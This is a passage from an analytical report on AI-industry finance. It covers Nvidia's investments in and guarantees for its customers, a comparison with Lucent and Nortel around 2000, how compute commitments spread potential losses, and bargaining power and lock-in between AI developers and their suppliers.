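Nvidia is also a CoreWeave customer. In 2023, it agreed to rent about $1.3 billion of capacity over four years. A larger contract followed in September 2025, with an initial value of $6.3 billion. It obliges Nvidia, until April 2032, to rent any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, even though that capacity runs on Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia pays little or nothing under this contract if CoreWeave finds enough other customers.

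Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave are small compared with CoreWeave's spending. In February 2026, CoreWeave planned to invest at least $30 billion that year, fifteen times what Nvidia had just put in. Most of the rest had to come from lenders and customers. Lenders care a great deal about whether CoreWeave will have customers, so Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity may have done more than its cash to help CoreWeave buy chips.

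Nvidia has its own reasons to rent cloud capacity, since training models and designing chips both take a lot of compute. But its rental contracts have grown large. Hudson Labs lists $29 billion of cloud service agreements at Nvidia in July 2026. By October, its future commitments to neoclouds had reached $32 billion, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Separating ordinary renting from support for a customer would require knowing how much of the capacity Nvidia's engineers use, which Nvidia does not publish.

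### Measuring the self-funded share

The largest share of sales to a customer that a supplier could have funded itself is the money it put into the customer divided by those sales. If a supplier puts $10 into a customer that buys $40 of its products, it funded at most 25% of those sales.

The true self-funded share may be lower because money is interchangeable. Suppose the customer has $10 from the supplier and $60 from sales and other investors, all in one bank account. It spends $40 on chips and $30 on wages and electricity, and nobody can say which dollars bought the chips. If the supplier's $10 went on wages, the self-funded share is zero. If every payment drew on the account in proportion, the share is $10 out of $70, or 14%. It reaches 25%, or $10 out of $40, only if all the supplier's money went on chips.

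A contract that forces the customer to spend the investment with the supplier barely changes this. The customer can spend the supplier's $10 on chips and use the $10 it would otherwise have spent on chips to pay wages. The requirement affects the customer's spending only if the supplier invests more than the customer would have spent on its products anyway.

The ratio measures only cash, so it leaves out the supplier's effect on other lenders. If a supplier buys $10 of new shares in a customer and a bank lends $30 as a result, the whole $40 order may depend on the supplier, although the bank provided three-quarters of the cash. Guarantees can have the same effect without any cash, so they add nothing to the self-funded share. Nvidia's largest guarantee is capped at $105 billion and supports a site in Ohio where each generation of hardware could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in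 sales, according to a company statement that Jon Peddie Research quotes.

### Nvidia's self-funded share in 2026

Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026. That was about 20% of its revenue for the period, which totalled about $294 billion. Revenue was about $81.5 billion in the first quarter, $96.2 billion in the second and $115.8 billion in the third. The first-quarter figure comes from the 18% second-quarter growth that Nvidia (2026) reported in August.

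In the same nine months of 2025, Nvidia spent $4.95 billion on stock, or 3% of its sales of about $148 billion. That percentage rose sixfold in a year, while sales doubled.

The 20% figure is too high as an estimate of self-funded sales. The $58.1 billion covers all kinds of stock, including shares in companies that buy nothing from Nvidia. Any shares that Nvidia bought from existing holders gave the companies no money. OpenAI may also take years to spend its $30 billion from Nvidia, which would be about half the total if Nvidia paid it all in this period.

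Customers may also have spent money in 2026 that Nvidia gave them earlier, which would raise the limit. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, or 8% of the $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for that year. If recipients saved all of that and spent it on Nvidia's chips in the following nine months, the limit would rise from 20% to 26%. Nvidia's rent payments to neoclouds also give customers cash. These commitments total $32 billion over several years, but even if they all fell due within one year, they would add only about eight percentage points at the current pace of sales.

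The market value of Nvidia's stakes is a poor measure of what it paid for them, because a stake can rise in value without giving the customer any more money to spend. Hudson Labs puts Nvidia's private holdings at $99 billion in July 2026, up from $22.3 billion. That increase is larger than the total Nvidia spent on stock in the nine months to October, so higher valuations probably account for a good part of it.

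The ratio also depends on which sales are counted. Nvidia's total revenue includes sales to hyperscalers, which don't need its funding, as well as to customers it funds. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the third quarter's data-centre sales into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The second group provided 41% of all revenue. If that share held for all nine months, the group bought about $120 billion from Nvidia, and Nvidia's stock purchases equalled 48% of that. This is a harsh test, because OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute from hyperscalers, and some of Nvidia's money must have returned through those purchases. A limit for Nvidia's funded customers alone would probably fall between 20% and 48%, but Nvidia does not publish the sales figures needed to calculate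 it.

### The case that demand is overstated

Critics who think these deals overstate demand rely on four claims: suppliers pay for a large part of their own sales; their customers could not have bought nearly as much without that money; the people and businesses that use AI pay too little to replace that money; and other investors put in money because they mistake supplier-backed orders for independent evidence of demand. In 2025, the economics writer Noah Smith and analysts at UBS and Morningstar argued instead that demand for AI was real and that supplier funding was small relative to sales.

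Their argument that supplier funding was small was strong when they made it, because Nvidia's stock purchases were then 3% of its sales. That share has since risen to 20%, which weakens the argument. It still holds for the company as a whole, because at least four-fifths of the cash that customers paid Nvidia in this period did not come from its stock purchases in the same period. Nvidia can also afford the purchases. Its operating income in the third quarter alone was $77.5 billion, more than it spent on stock in nine months.

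The growth in Nvidia's sales is more concerning than the totals. According to secwatch.observer, sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195% from a year earlier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in that earlier quarter, so sales to hyperscalers must have grown by about 71%. Buyers other than hyperscalers therefore accounted for more than half of the increase in data-centre sales. They include the neoclouds that Nvidia invests in and rents from, but also manufacturers, governments and others that get no money from Nvidia, so the figures show where the dependence could be growing but not how large it is.

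It is harder to establish whether customers could have bought the chips without Nvidia's help. OpenAI raised $80 billion from Amazon and SoftBank in the same round, so it could probably have found much of Nvidia's $30 billion elsewhere, perhaps at a lower valuation. A small neocloud has fewer options. Osmonbekov reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company would help finance data centres for selected customers after looking closely at their plans. Customers that could borrow cheaply on their own would have little reason to ask for this help.

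This claim matters less while chips are scarce. Kress also said that Nvidia's suppliers "are working feverishly to build more", which suggests that Nvidia can sell nearly everything it can get made. If so, another buyer would take the chips of any customer that dropped out for lack of funding. Nvidia's money would then affect who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. Nvidia has a reason to care who gets them, because Amazon and Google design competing chips, and OpenAI and the neoclouds give it large customers outside the hyperscalers. But a shortage can end quickly. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the third quarter, and it will need buyers for what they produce.

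What users pay matters most, and Nvidia's accounts don't show it. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $130 billion a year at their latest annualised rates. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will spend more than $800 billion on capital investment in 2026. Comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the gap, because data centres last for years and also run search engines, advertising and ordinary business software. If everything the five companies bought in 2026 lasted five years, it would cost $160 billion a year, before electricity, wages and interest, which is similar in scale to users' spending. But each further $800 billion, starting in 2027, would add another $160 billion to the annual cost, so the investment makes sense only if users' spending keeps growing very fast.

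The evidence on that point from the two largest developers is mixed. Anthropic's customers more than cover its compute bill, whereas OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn and investors, including Nvidia, still cover part of its costs. In August, Huang argued that demand had broadened from a year earlier, when "one lab alone was driving the buildout", to many labs. That is good news for Nvidia if the newer developers have paying customers, but it is also an admission of how narrow demand was in 2025. Nvidia has since invested in several of the developers that broadened it, including Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

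Other investors can react strongly to such deals. AMD's shares rose 24% on the day it announced its deal with OpenAI, adding about $63 billion to its market value. The warrants it gave OpenAI were worth $26 billion at the earlier share price. AMD disclosed them in the same announcement, so investors weren't deceived. They may have been right that a large customer would make AMD's chips more attractive to others, but OpenAI was receiving a tenth of AMD in return for its order.

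Central bankers mostly do not go as far as saying that the deals inflate demand. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, writes that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That claim is easier to defend. The figures show that Nvidia's cash does not pay for most of its own sales, but they do not show how much customers would buy if Nvidia stopped investing, renting and guaranteeing, because nobody has seen the market without that support since the support became large.

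### Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare these deals with the loans that telecoms-equipment makers made to their customers around 2000. Deregulation in the United States had brought in many new phone and internet carriers, few of which made a profit. Lucent and Nortel, the two largest equipment makers in North America, lent some of them the money to buy switches and fibre-optic gear.

The table compares what they had promised customers with two figures for Nvidia. Lucent's total includes guarantees and loans that customers had not yet drawn, so the closest match is Nvidia's guarantees, which Osmonbekov puts at $118 billion. Nvidia's stock purchases are less comparable because that cash has already been spent.

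| Supplier | Support for customers | Sales | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucent, 2000 | $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees promised | $34 billion in a year | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | $3.1 billion of loans promised | $30 billion in a year | 10% |
| Nvidia, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion of stock bought | $294 billion in nine months | 20% |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | $118 billion of guarantees | $362 billion in a year | 33% |

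Relative to sales, Nvidia's guarantees are larger than the support Lucent had promised, and its stock purchases are somewhat smaller. Nvidia would have looked much safer than Lucent in 2025, when its stock purchases were 3% of sales and its guarantees were only a few billion dollars.

Lucent's dealings with Winstar show how lending to customers can distort a supplier's sales. Winstar connected office buildings to phone and internet networks by radio, and Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent set aside about $700 million for the loss. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had used its control over Winstar's credit to make Winstar buy equipment well before it needed any. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009, and Lucent's successor had to return $188 million.

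In its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years, Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for customers' unpaid bills and loans, but lost sales hurt it far more. Its annual revenue fell from about $34 billion to $12 billion in two years, and Nortel's from about $30 billion to less than $11 billion, as carriers stopped building networks. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" in the same way, to falling chip sales and to falling values of the companies it has invested in. Lost sales would probably hurt Nvidia more too. If it lost all of the $99 billion in private stakes it held in July, the loss would still be smaller than its third-quarter revenue.

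The comparison between Nvidia and Lucent is weakest for their customers. Lucent lent to young carriers that had few users and little cash, while 52% of Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses. Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s carried no traffic when its owners failed, whereas AI developers complain of too little compute. By 2001, Lucent also had to borrow billions of dollars to keep operating. Nvidia funds its investments from profit, so if a stake loses its value, Nvidia records a loss but has no loan to repay on that stake.

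In other respects, the AI boom may be riskier than the telecoms boom was. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US data-centre build-out will cost an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the telecoms build-out took. Fibre stayed useful for decades, and internet companies later bought it cheaply from bankrupt carriers. GPUs lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out, so lenders who seized them after a crash would recover less.

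The hyperscalers' cash is the best reason to expect a different outcome, because Nvidia's best customers can still pay without its help. That advantage is shrinking as they borrow more. The Fed, which made the telecoms comparison itself, found that strong cash flows had limited hyperscalers' need to borrow until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five largest builders to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) describes a study of ten large technology companies up to early 2026 by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They found that the companies building data centres increasingly borrow, while chip makers still pay for their own expansion. Lichtenberg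 reports that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the bonds and other debt that financially strong companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

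## Commitments and guarantees: who would bear the losses

Companies in the AI supply chain have promised one another far more money than they have borrowed. They have agreed to buy compute years in advance, to rent data centres that are still under construction, and to pay other companies' bills if those companies fail. These promises help builders raise money, because a bank that would refuse a small data-centre company may lend to one with Microsoft as its future tenant. If users pay for less AI than the builders expect, these promises will largely determine who takes the loss.

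### How the promises work

Most compute commitments are take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer owes a minimum payment for delivered capacity even if it doesn't use it. Under US accounting rules, most of the contract stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery, because neither side has yet met its obligations. Until then, the buyer records no liability and describes the commitment in the notes to its accounts.

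Leases of a building or of particular machines go on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can start using them. The tenant then records the present value of the remaining rent. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years appears in the notes as $15 billion, but on the balance sheet, at an interest rate of 5%, as about $10.4 billion.

A residual-value guarantee protects a lender or landlord against a fall in the price of chips or buildings. Suppose a neocloud has borrowed against its GPUs and defaults with $50 still to repay. The lender seizes the chips and sells them for $25. If the chip maker had guaranteed a value of at least $40, it pays the lender $15, and the lender loses the remaining $10.

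"Backstop" is a looser word for any promise to step in, such as paying a tenant's rent or renting capacity that nobody else wants. Guarantors generally record only a small estimated value for these promises, or the loss they consider probable. They disclose the maximum they could have to pay in the notes to their financial statements.

Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana, and Meta agreed to rent it under leases with an initial term of only four years. Four years of rent would not reassure anyone lending for much longer, so Meta also guaranteed that it would cover part of any loss in the campus's value if it left within 16 years. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that payments under the guarantee are not probable, so "no liability has been recorded to date". This treatment follows the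 rules, but it leaves the guarantee that reassured lenders out of Meta's liabilities.

### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Fed's Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026 found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. Lichtenberg quotes the report as saying that large companies can support weaker ones this way "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets".

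| Fed figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $3 trillion of commitments | The most that the seven companies could have to pay under future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, as of mid-2026 | What OpenAI, Anthropic, neoclouds and data-centre builders owe |
| Over $680 billion of new debt | Debt tied to advanced computing that companies issued in 2026, up to October | Debt that borrowers placed directly with private lenders |
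| Close to $1 trillion of bank exposure | What the largest US banks have at stake with large technology firms, data-centre builders, special-purpose companies, private-credit funds and utilities | Smaller banks, and lenders that are not banks |

The middle figure includes some debt that is not sold to the general public. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counted securities that companies sell only to large institutions under a US rule called 144A, but left out private placements, which borrowers negotiate with a small group of lenders. The Fed separately estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding in October.

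Adding the three figures in the table would count the same data centres several times. Suppose a builder borrows $6 from a bank and sells $4 of bonds to build a $10 data centre, and Microsoft signs a lease for $15 of rent. The rent belongs in the first figure, the bonds in the second and the loan in the third, for a total of $25, even though the builder will use the rent to repay the bonds and the loan. The figures also differ in kind, because the first is a maximum spread over decades, the second is new debt issued over less than a year, and the third is a total at one moment.

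Mark (2026), in *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads*, adds about $800 billion of recorded debt at the seven companies to their $3 trillion of commitments. The Fed warned that the two are "not directly comparable", because it did not discount the commitments to account for how far in the future they are due. According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England did a similar calculation for the hyperscalers and got just over $4 trillion, which it called potential exposure. That label is accurate if it isn't read as a forecast of losses.

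Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the Fed's $3 trillion figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Purchase and supply contracts made up $1.93 trillion of this, and future leases made up $1.14 trillion. Guarantees for other companies came to only $115 billion, or 4%, even counted at their maximum, so most of the total is what the seven expect to spend on their own operations. Alphabet had $707 billion of supply, energy and content contracts, though content has little to do with renting out compute. Microsoft had the most future leases, at $329.1 billion.

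The small share of guarantees makes the $3 trillion less alarming, but we can't tell from it how much the seven could lose if a developer failed. Microsoft must pay rent on a building it leased to serve OpenAI even if OpenAI no longer needs the building, so it has taken on much of OpenAI's risk without giving a guarantee. The Fed's figures combine such leases with those that serve thousands of ordinary cloud customers.

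### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe

OpenAI is privately held, so outsiders have to piece together its obligations from the companies it pays. The largest reported contract is with Oracle. In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of compute over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle's backlog had just jumped to $455 billion, but its results did not show how much of that came from OpenAI. On the reported terms, OpenAI would owe Oracle about $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

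Oracle may have to keep paying for data centres after OpenAI's commitment to it ends. In late 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI did not renew after five years, Oracle would need other customers for at least a decade.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus raised the company's purchase and lease obligations from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year until 2045.

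Anthropic's annualised revenue of $80 billion would just cover the first year's obligations, with little left for wages. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer as new, so most of the $81.3 billion from the listing should have gone to the company. That would pay for nearly 14 months of commitments at the first year's rate, but only about eight months at the later, higher rate. Anthropic therefore needs much higher revenue by 2028, but as Kahn points out, its customers are free to leave.

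At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of possible growth so that it can meet its obligations even if demand disappoints. This rule is cautious if the forecasts are good, but even then it leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of slower growth. Anthropic has since signed very large contracts, including the one with SpaceX.

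The table marks a promise as firm if the buyer owes a minimum regardless of use, conditional if a payment depends on some other event, and cancellable if a party can drop it without penalty.

| Promise | Amount | Public record | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | Anthropic's prospectus | Firm, payable as the clouds deliver |
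| Anthropic's other purchases and leases | About $625 billion | Anthropic's prospectus | Mixed: some require payment for unused capacity |
| OpenAI to Oracle | About $300 billion | Press report | Reportedly signed, terms confidential |
| OpenAI to Microsoft | $250 billion | Microsoft's announcement and filings | Signed, yearly schedule unpublished |
| OpenAI to Amazon | $138 billion | Announcements in November 2025 and February 2026 | Signed, terms largely confidential |
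| OpenAI to CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | CoreWeave's announcements and filings | Firm, payable as CoreWeave delivers |
| Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia's filings | Conditional on OpenAI's default or insolvency |
| Nvidia's promise to rent from CoreWeave | $6.3 billion initially | CoreWeave's filings | Conditional on unsold capacity |
| Nvidia's original plan to invest in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent | Cancellable, and since replaced |

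Headline totals often mix these categories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The periods differ, but the lower figure suggests that OpenAI had considerable freedom to reduce the commitments in the higher one.

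Some of the money for meeting firm commitments is conditional. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Google did so and Anthropic missed the targets, Anthropic could lose the funding just as its own income fell short.

Broadcom's notes have a different weakness because the debt grows over time. They cover the rent on Anthropic's chips, and interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, $1 billion of rent would become about $1.54 billion of debt after five years. The arrangement reduces the cash due in the early years, when revenue is lowest, but Broadcom would be owed the most if Anthropic failed late.

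### Nvidia's guarantees

According to *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), the press reported $600 billion of financing between Nvidia and OpenAI in July 2026, but the guarantee Nvidia signed in August was for $105 billion. It supports a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments.

The guarantee shrinks over 20 years and takes effect in stages, as each lease starts, so it does little to protect SB Energy's lenders if construction stalls. Construction could stall because the campus needs new power plants. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy disclosed that it had no agreement of any kind with a government body on funding them.

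Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee on 17 August, too late for the Fed's mid-year chart. Nvidia's guarantees totaled $3.5 billion in the filing that Cape Fear Advisors used for its count, but had reached $118 billion by late October. Adding the Ohio guarantee alone would raise the seven companies' total from $115 billion to $220 billion.

Nvidia's support for CoreWeave can take effect before anyone defaults. Nvidia has promised to rent CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which could replace some of the lost rent if OpenAI stopped using CoreWeave. At its initial value of $6.3 billion, the promise would cover at most 28% of OpenAI's $22.4 billion in contracts, and less if other customers had left too. In January 2026, the companies also announced that Nvidia would use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings, but they did not give an amount.

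### Following a $20 shortfall

A hypothetical developer owes a cloud company $60 a year for compute but earns only $40 from its customers. Investors have been covering the other $20. When they stop, the developer pays the cloud company all $40 it earns, leaving $20 unpaid. The example ignores wages and other costs, which would increase the shortfall.

The cloud company spends $15 a year on electricity and staff and owes a lender $35 a year for its chips. It used to make a profit of $10 a year. Its revenue is now $40, which leaves $25 for the lender after running costs, $10 less than it owes. A chip maker has guaranteed up to $6 a year of the cloud company's loan payments, so it pays $6 and the lender is left $4 short.

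| Company | Before | After | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company's profit | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Guarantor's payment | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| Lender's receipts | $35 | $31 | $4 |
| Total loss | | | $20 |

The cloud company's owners lose first, and the guarantee moves most of the remaining loss from the lender to the chip maker. If the cloud company had no loans, its owners would bear the whole $20. If it made no profit, its owners would have none to lose, and the lender would still be $14 short after the chip maker paid.

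The result also depends on how much the cloud company can earn from the unused machines. The developer can now pay for only two-thirds of the capacity, so the cloud company can offer the other third to someone else. At the old price, that third would bring in $20, and only the developer would have a problem. At half the old price, it would bring in $10, which is enough to pay the lender in full without the guarantor, but the cloud company would still lose its profit.

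A complete collapse could cost much more or very little, depending on what the developer's customers did next. If the developer closed and its customers gave up on AI, the cloud company would lose all $60. If those customers moved to a competitor that rented the same machines, it might recover much of the $60. The contracts determine who pays first, but the long-run loss depends on final demand.

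Suppliers cannot count on collecting the full value of a contract from a bankrupt customer. US bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company to abandon contracts that neither side has finished performing. The supplier may claim damages, but it has to share whatever is left with other unsecured creditors. The law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent at three years' worth or less for most long leases. A 20-year lease is therefore much safer for a landlord if a solvent guarantor backs it.

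But a guarantor from the same industry may be financially weakest when the landlord needs its help, because the slump that triggers the guarantee also reduces the guarantor's sales and the value of its shares in customers. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, and Francis notes that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied the term to circular AI financing in October 2026. According to Mark, the IMF counted 14 such deals, in which companies received $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future purchases.

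### How losses could spread

Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier layers of data-centre debt. Some of these holders have little room for losses. 樊, summarising the Fed's report, notes that prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were withdrawing more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Borrowing by the largest life insurers also remained near its historical high.

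Banks are connected to these lenders as well as to the technology companies. A bank may lend to a private-credit fund that lends to a data-centre builder. The fund's investors absorb losses before the bank does, so a moderate loss may never reach the bank. But a fund that needs cash quickly may have to sell other loans, which lowers the price of similar loans held by others.

In its November review, the European Central Bank judges that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their strong links with non-banks. It also finds AI financing opaque because the companies involved own shares in one another and promise to buy from and lend to one another. The ECB's calmer view of banks is consistent with the Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion, which measures the largest US banks' total exposure to a broad group of companies, including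 strong ones. Most of that amount would not be lost in an AI slump.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was fairly reassuring about direct losses in a speech in Milan on 16 November. He said the debt behind the AI boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He worried more about hedge funds, whose borrowing is the highest since the Fed's records began in 2013. If AI shares fell sharply, these funds might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further.

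Barr's other concern was that "it is hard to know where risk resides". When investors cannot tell which companies are at risk, they may sell the shares and bonds of healthy companies along with those of weak ones. Mutual promises make this more likely. If OpenAI missed a payment, investors could not look up how much each supplier depends on its rent, so selling their holdings in all the suppliers may seem safer than waiting.

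The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress in one market has become more likely to reach another. It adds that spillovers between markets had been limited during the swings of the preceding months. The financial system has therefore coped with changes in sentiment about AI, but it has not yet had to cope with the failure of a large developer.

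People in the markets have also become more worried about AI. In the autumn survey for the Fed's report, 87% of 23 contacts named it as a leading risk, according to EconoTimes, up from half of 20 in the spring. The samples are tiny, and respondents were also thinking of high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the survey is weak evidence of concern about guarantees in particular.

### Would cash flow and reusable data centres contain the loss?

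Hyperscalers could absorb the loss of a major developer without coming close to failure, because OpenAI and Anthropic supply only a small part of Microsoft's and Alphabet's total revenue. If the entire $105 billion guarantee fell due at once, Nvidia could cover it with about four months of operating income at the third-quarter rate. Shareholders would lose money, but lenders to these companies would probably be repaid.

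Data centres can also change tenants. Chips that train one company's models can usually train another's, and hyperscalers can use spare machines for their own products. Autumn 2026 was a good time to look for a new tenant, because chips were scarce and Anthropic was growing quickly while OpenAI's revenue was flat. If OpenAI had failed then because customers preferred Claude, Anthropic would have needed much of the compute OpenAI gave up.

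This argument is much weaker if overall demand for AI disappoints. Every cloud company would be looking for tenants at once, and the price of compute could fall far below the half price that still protected the lender in the example. The problem would get worse over time, because the chips age quickly. The building and its power connection last much longer, but they make up only about a third of a campus's cost.

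The hyperscalers also have less cash to spare now that their investment is on course to exceed their operating cash flow. Cutting that investment would quickly release cash, but it would also pass the slump on to the chip makers, builders and neoclouds that earn income from it. Barr warned that disappointing returns could slow the whole economy through weaker investment and lower spending by households and businesses.

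Barr also compared the build-out with the telecoms boom, and the evidence so far supports the optimists. Measured from the start of each boom, the large cloud companies had not yet invested or borrowed more than the telecoms companies. That may change, because the Fed expects investment to outpace that of the 1990s soon, and borrowing for advanced computing is already more than five times its 2023 level.

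A company's strong cash flow protects lenders only if that company has promised to pay. When a builder's tenant is Microsoft, its lender can rely on Microsoft's profits, whatever happens to OpenAI. A lender has no such claim if the builder rents directly to OpenAI, unless a company like Nvidia has guaranteed the rent. Microsoft also has no duty to rescue Oracle or CoreWeave if OpenAI stops paying them, and in a general slump it might instead buy their machines cheaply.

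Losses would therefore probably be worst among companies that have borrowed heavily to serve one or two developers, and among the funds and insurers that lent to them. Oracle is the largest company in this position. It has other profitable businesses, but investors already treat it as a riskier borrower than the hyperscalers. Francis reports that Oracle paid up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion in the autumn of 2026, and according to Mark, banks have been trying to sell loans tied to its data-centre projects.

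## Lock-in and bargaining power between developers and their suppliers

A company's dependence on a partner is what it would lose if the partner left. That loss grows with the monthly damage and with how many months it would take to replace the partner. Contracts show how much two companies trade, but not how much either would lose without the other.

Suppose a developer rents $50 million of compute a month from a large cloud company and pays a small manufacturer $1 million a month for networking parts. If the cloud company left, the developer could replace it within a month, losing $60 million of sales in the meantime. If the parts maker left, the developer would lose $20 million of sales a month for nine months, or $180 million in total. Measured by lost sales, the developer depends three times as much on the parts maker, even though it spends 50 times as much with the cloud company.

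ASML is a chokepoint, a supplier that many firms need and cannot soon replace. Its sales are far smaller than Nvidia's, but no other company makes the machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips.

Dependence also differs from lock-in, meaning the technical or contractual barriers that keep a firm with its present partner. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX under two agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, roughly twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its compute in the first half of 2026. The short notice period means Anthropic has little lock-in, but it still depends on SpaceX, which owns a competing developer. If SpaceX ended the agreements, Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity in three months.

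### How alternatives affect the price

Suppose a deal between a developer and a cloud company creates $100 of value. Without it, the developer could get $20 from its next-best option, and the cloud company could get $60 by renting its machines to others. Neither will accept a deal that gives it less. The deal is worth $20 more than the two alternatives combined, and if the companies split this gain equally, the developer gets $30 and the cloud company $70.

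In general, if the deal is worth V and the alternatives are worth d to the developer and c to the cloud company, the developer gets

d + (V − d − c)/2

The mathematician John Nash derived this rule in 1950 for two equally skilled bargainers. Real negotiations are less even, and a developer that is about to run out of compute may accept less than half the gain.

If a second host raises the developer's alternative to $35, only $5 of gain remains to share. The developer gets $37.50 and the cloud company gets $62.50. The developer is $7.50 better off even if it never moves any work to the second host. If the alternative rose above $40, the developer would do better to leave.

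The table shows how other changes would affect the starting split.

| Situation | Developer's alternative | Cloud's alternative | Developer gets | Cloud gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $20 | $60 | $30 | $70 |
| A second host makes an offer | $35 | $60 | $37.50 | $62.50 |
| A second host makes the same offer, but moving costs $15 | $20 | $60 | $30 | $70 |
| The developer owes the cloud $10 even if it leaves | $10 | $70 | $20 | $80 |
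| Other customers are waiting for the machines | $20 | $70 | $25 | $75 |
| The machines suit only this developer | $20 | $30 | $45 | $55 |

A moving cost can cancel the whole benefit of a second host. A minimum payment is worse for the developer than a moving cost of the same size. A $10 moving cost would reduce the developer's share by $5, but a $10 minimum payment to the cloud company would reduce it by $10, because it also improves the cloud company's alternative. Agreeing to a minimum payment can still be sensible, because developers usually get cheaper or more certain supply in return.

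### Where lock-in comes from

Some lock-in comes from software, because the code developers write to tell one family of chips how to carry out a model's calculations often won't run on another. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia chips and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers used CUDA.

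Software that ties a developer to Nvidia can make it easier to change clouds, since nearly every cloud company rents out Nvidia chips. A developer that leaves Amazon's Trainium has to change both its chips and its cloud. Even changing only the cloud can take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's Azure in July 2019, and FTC staff found from OpenAI's public code that it was still moving 17 months later.

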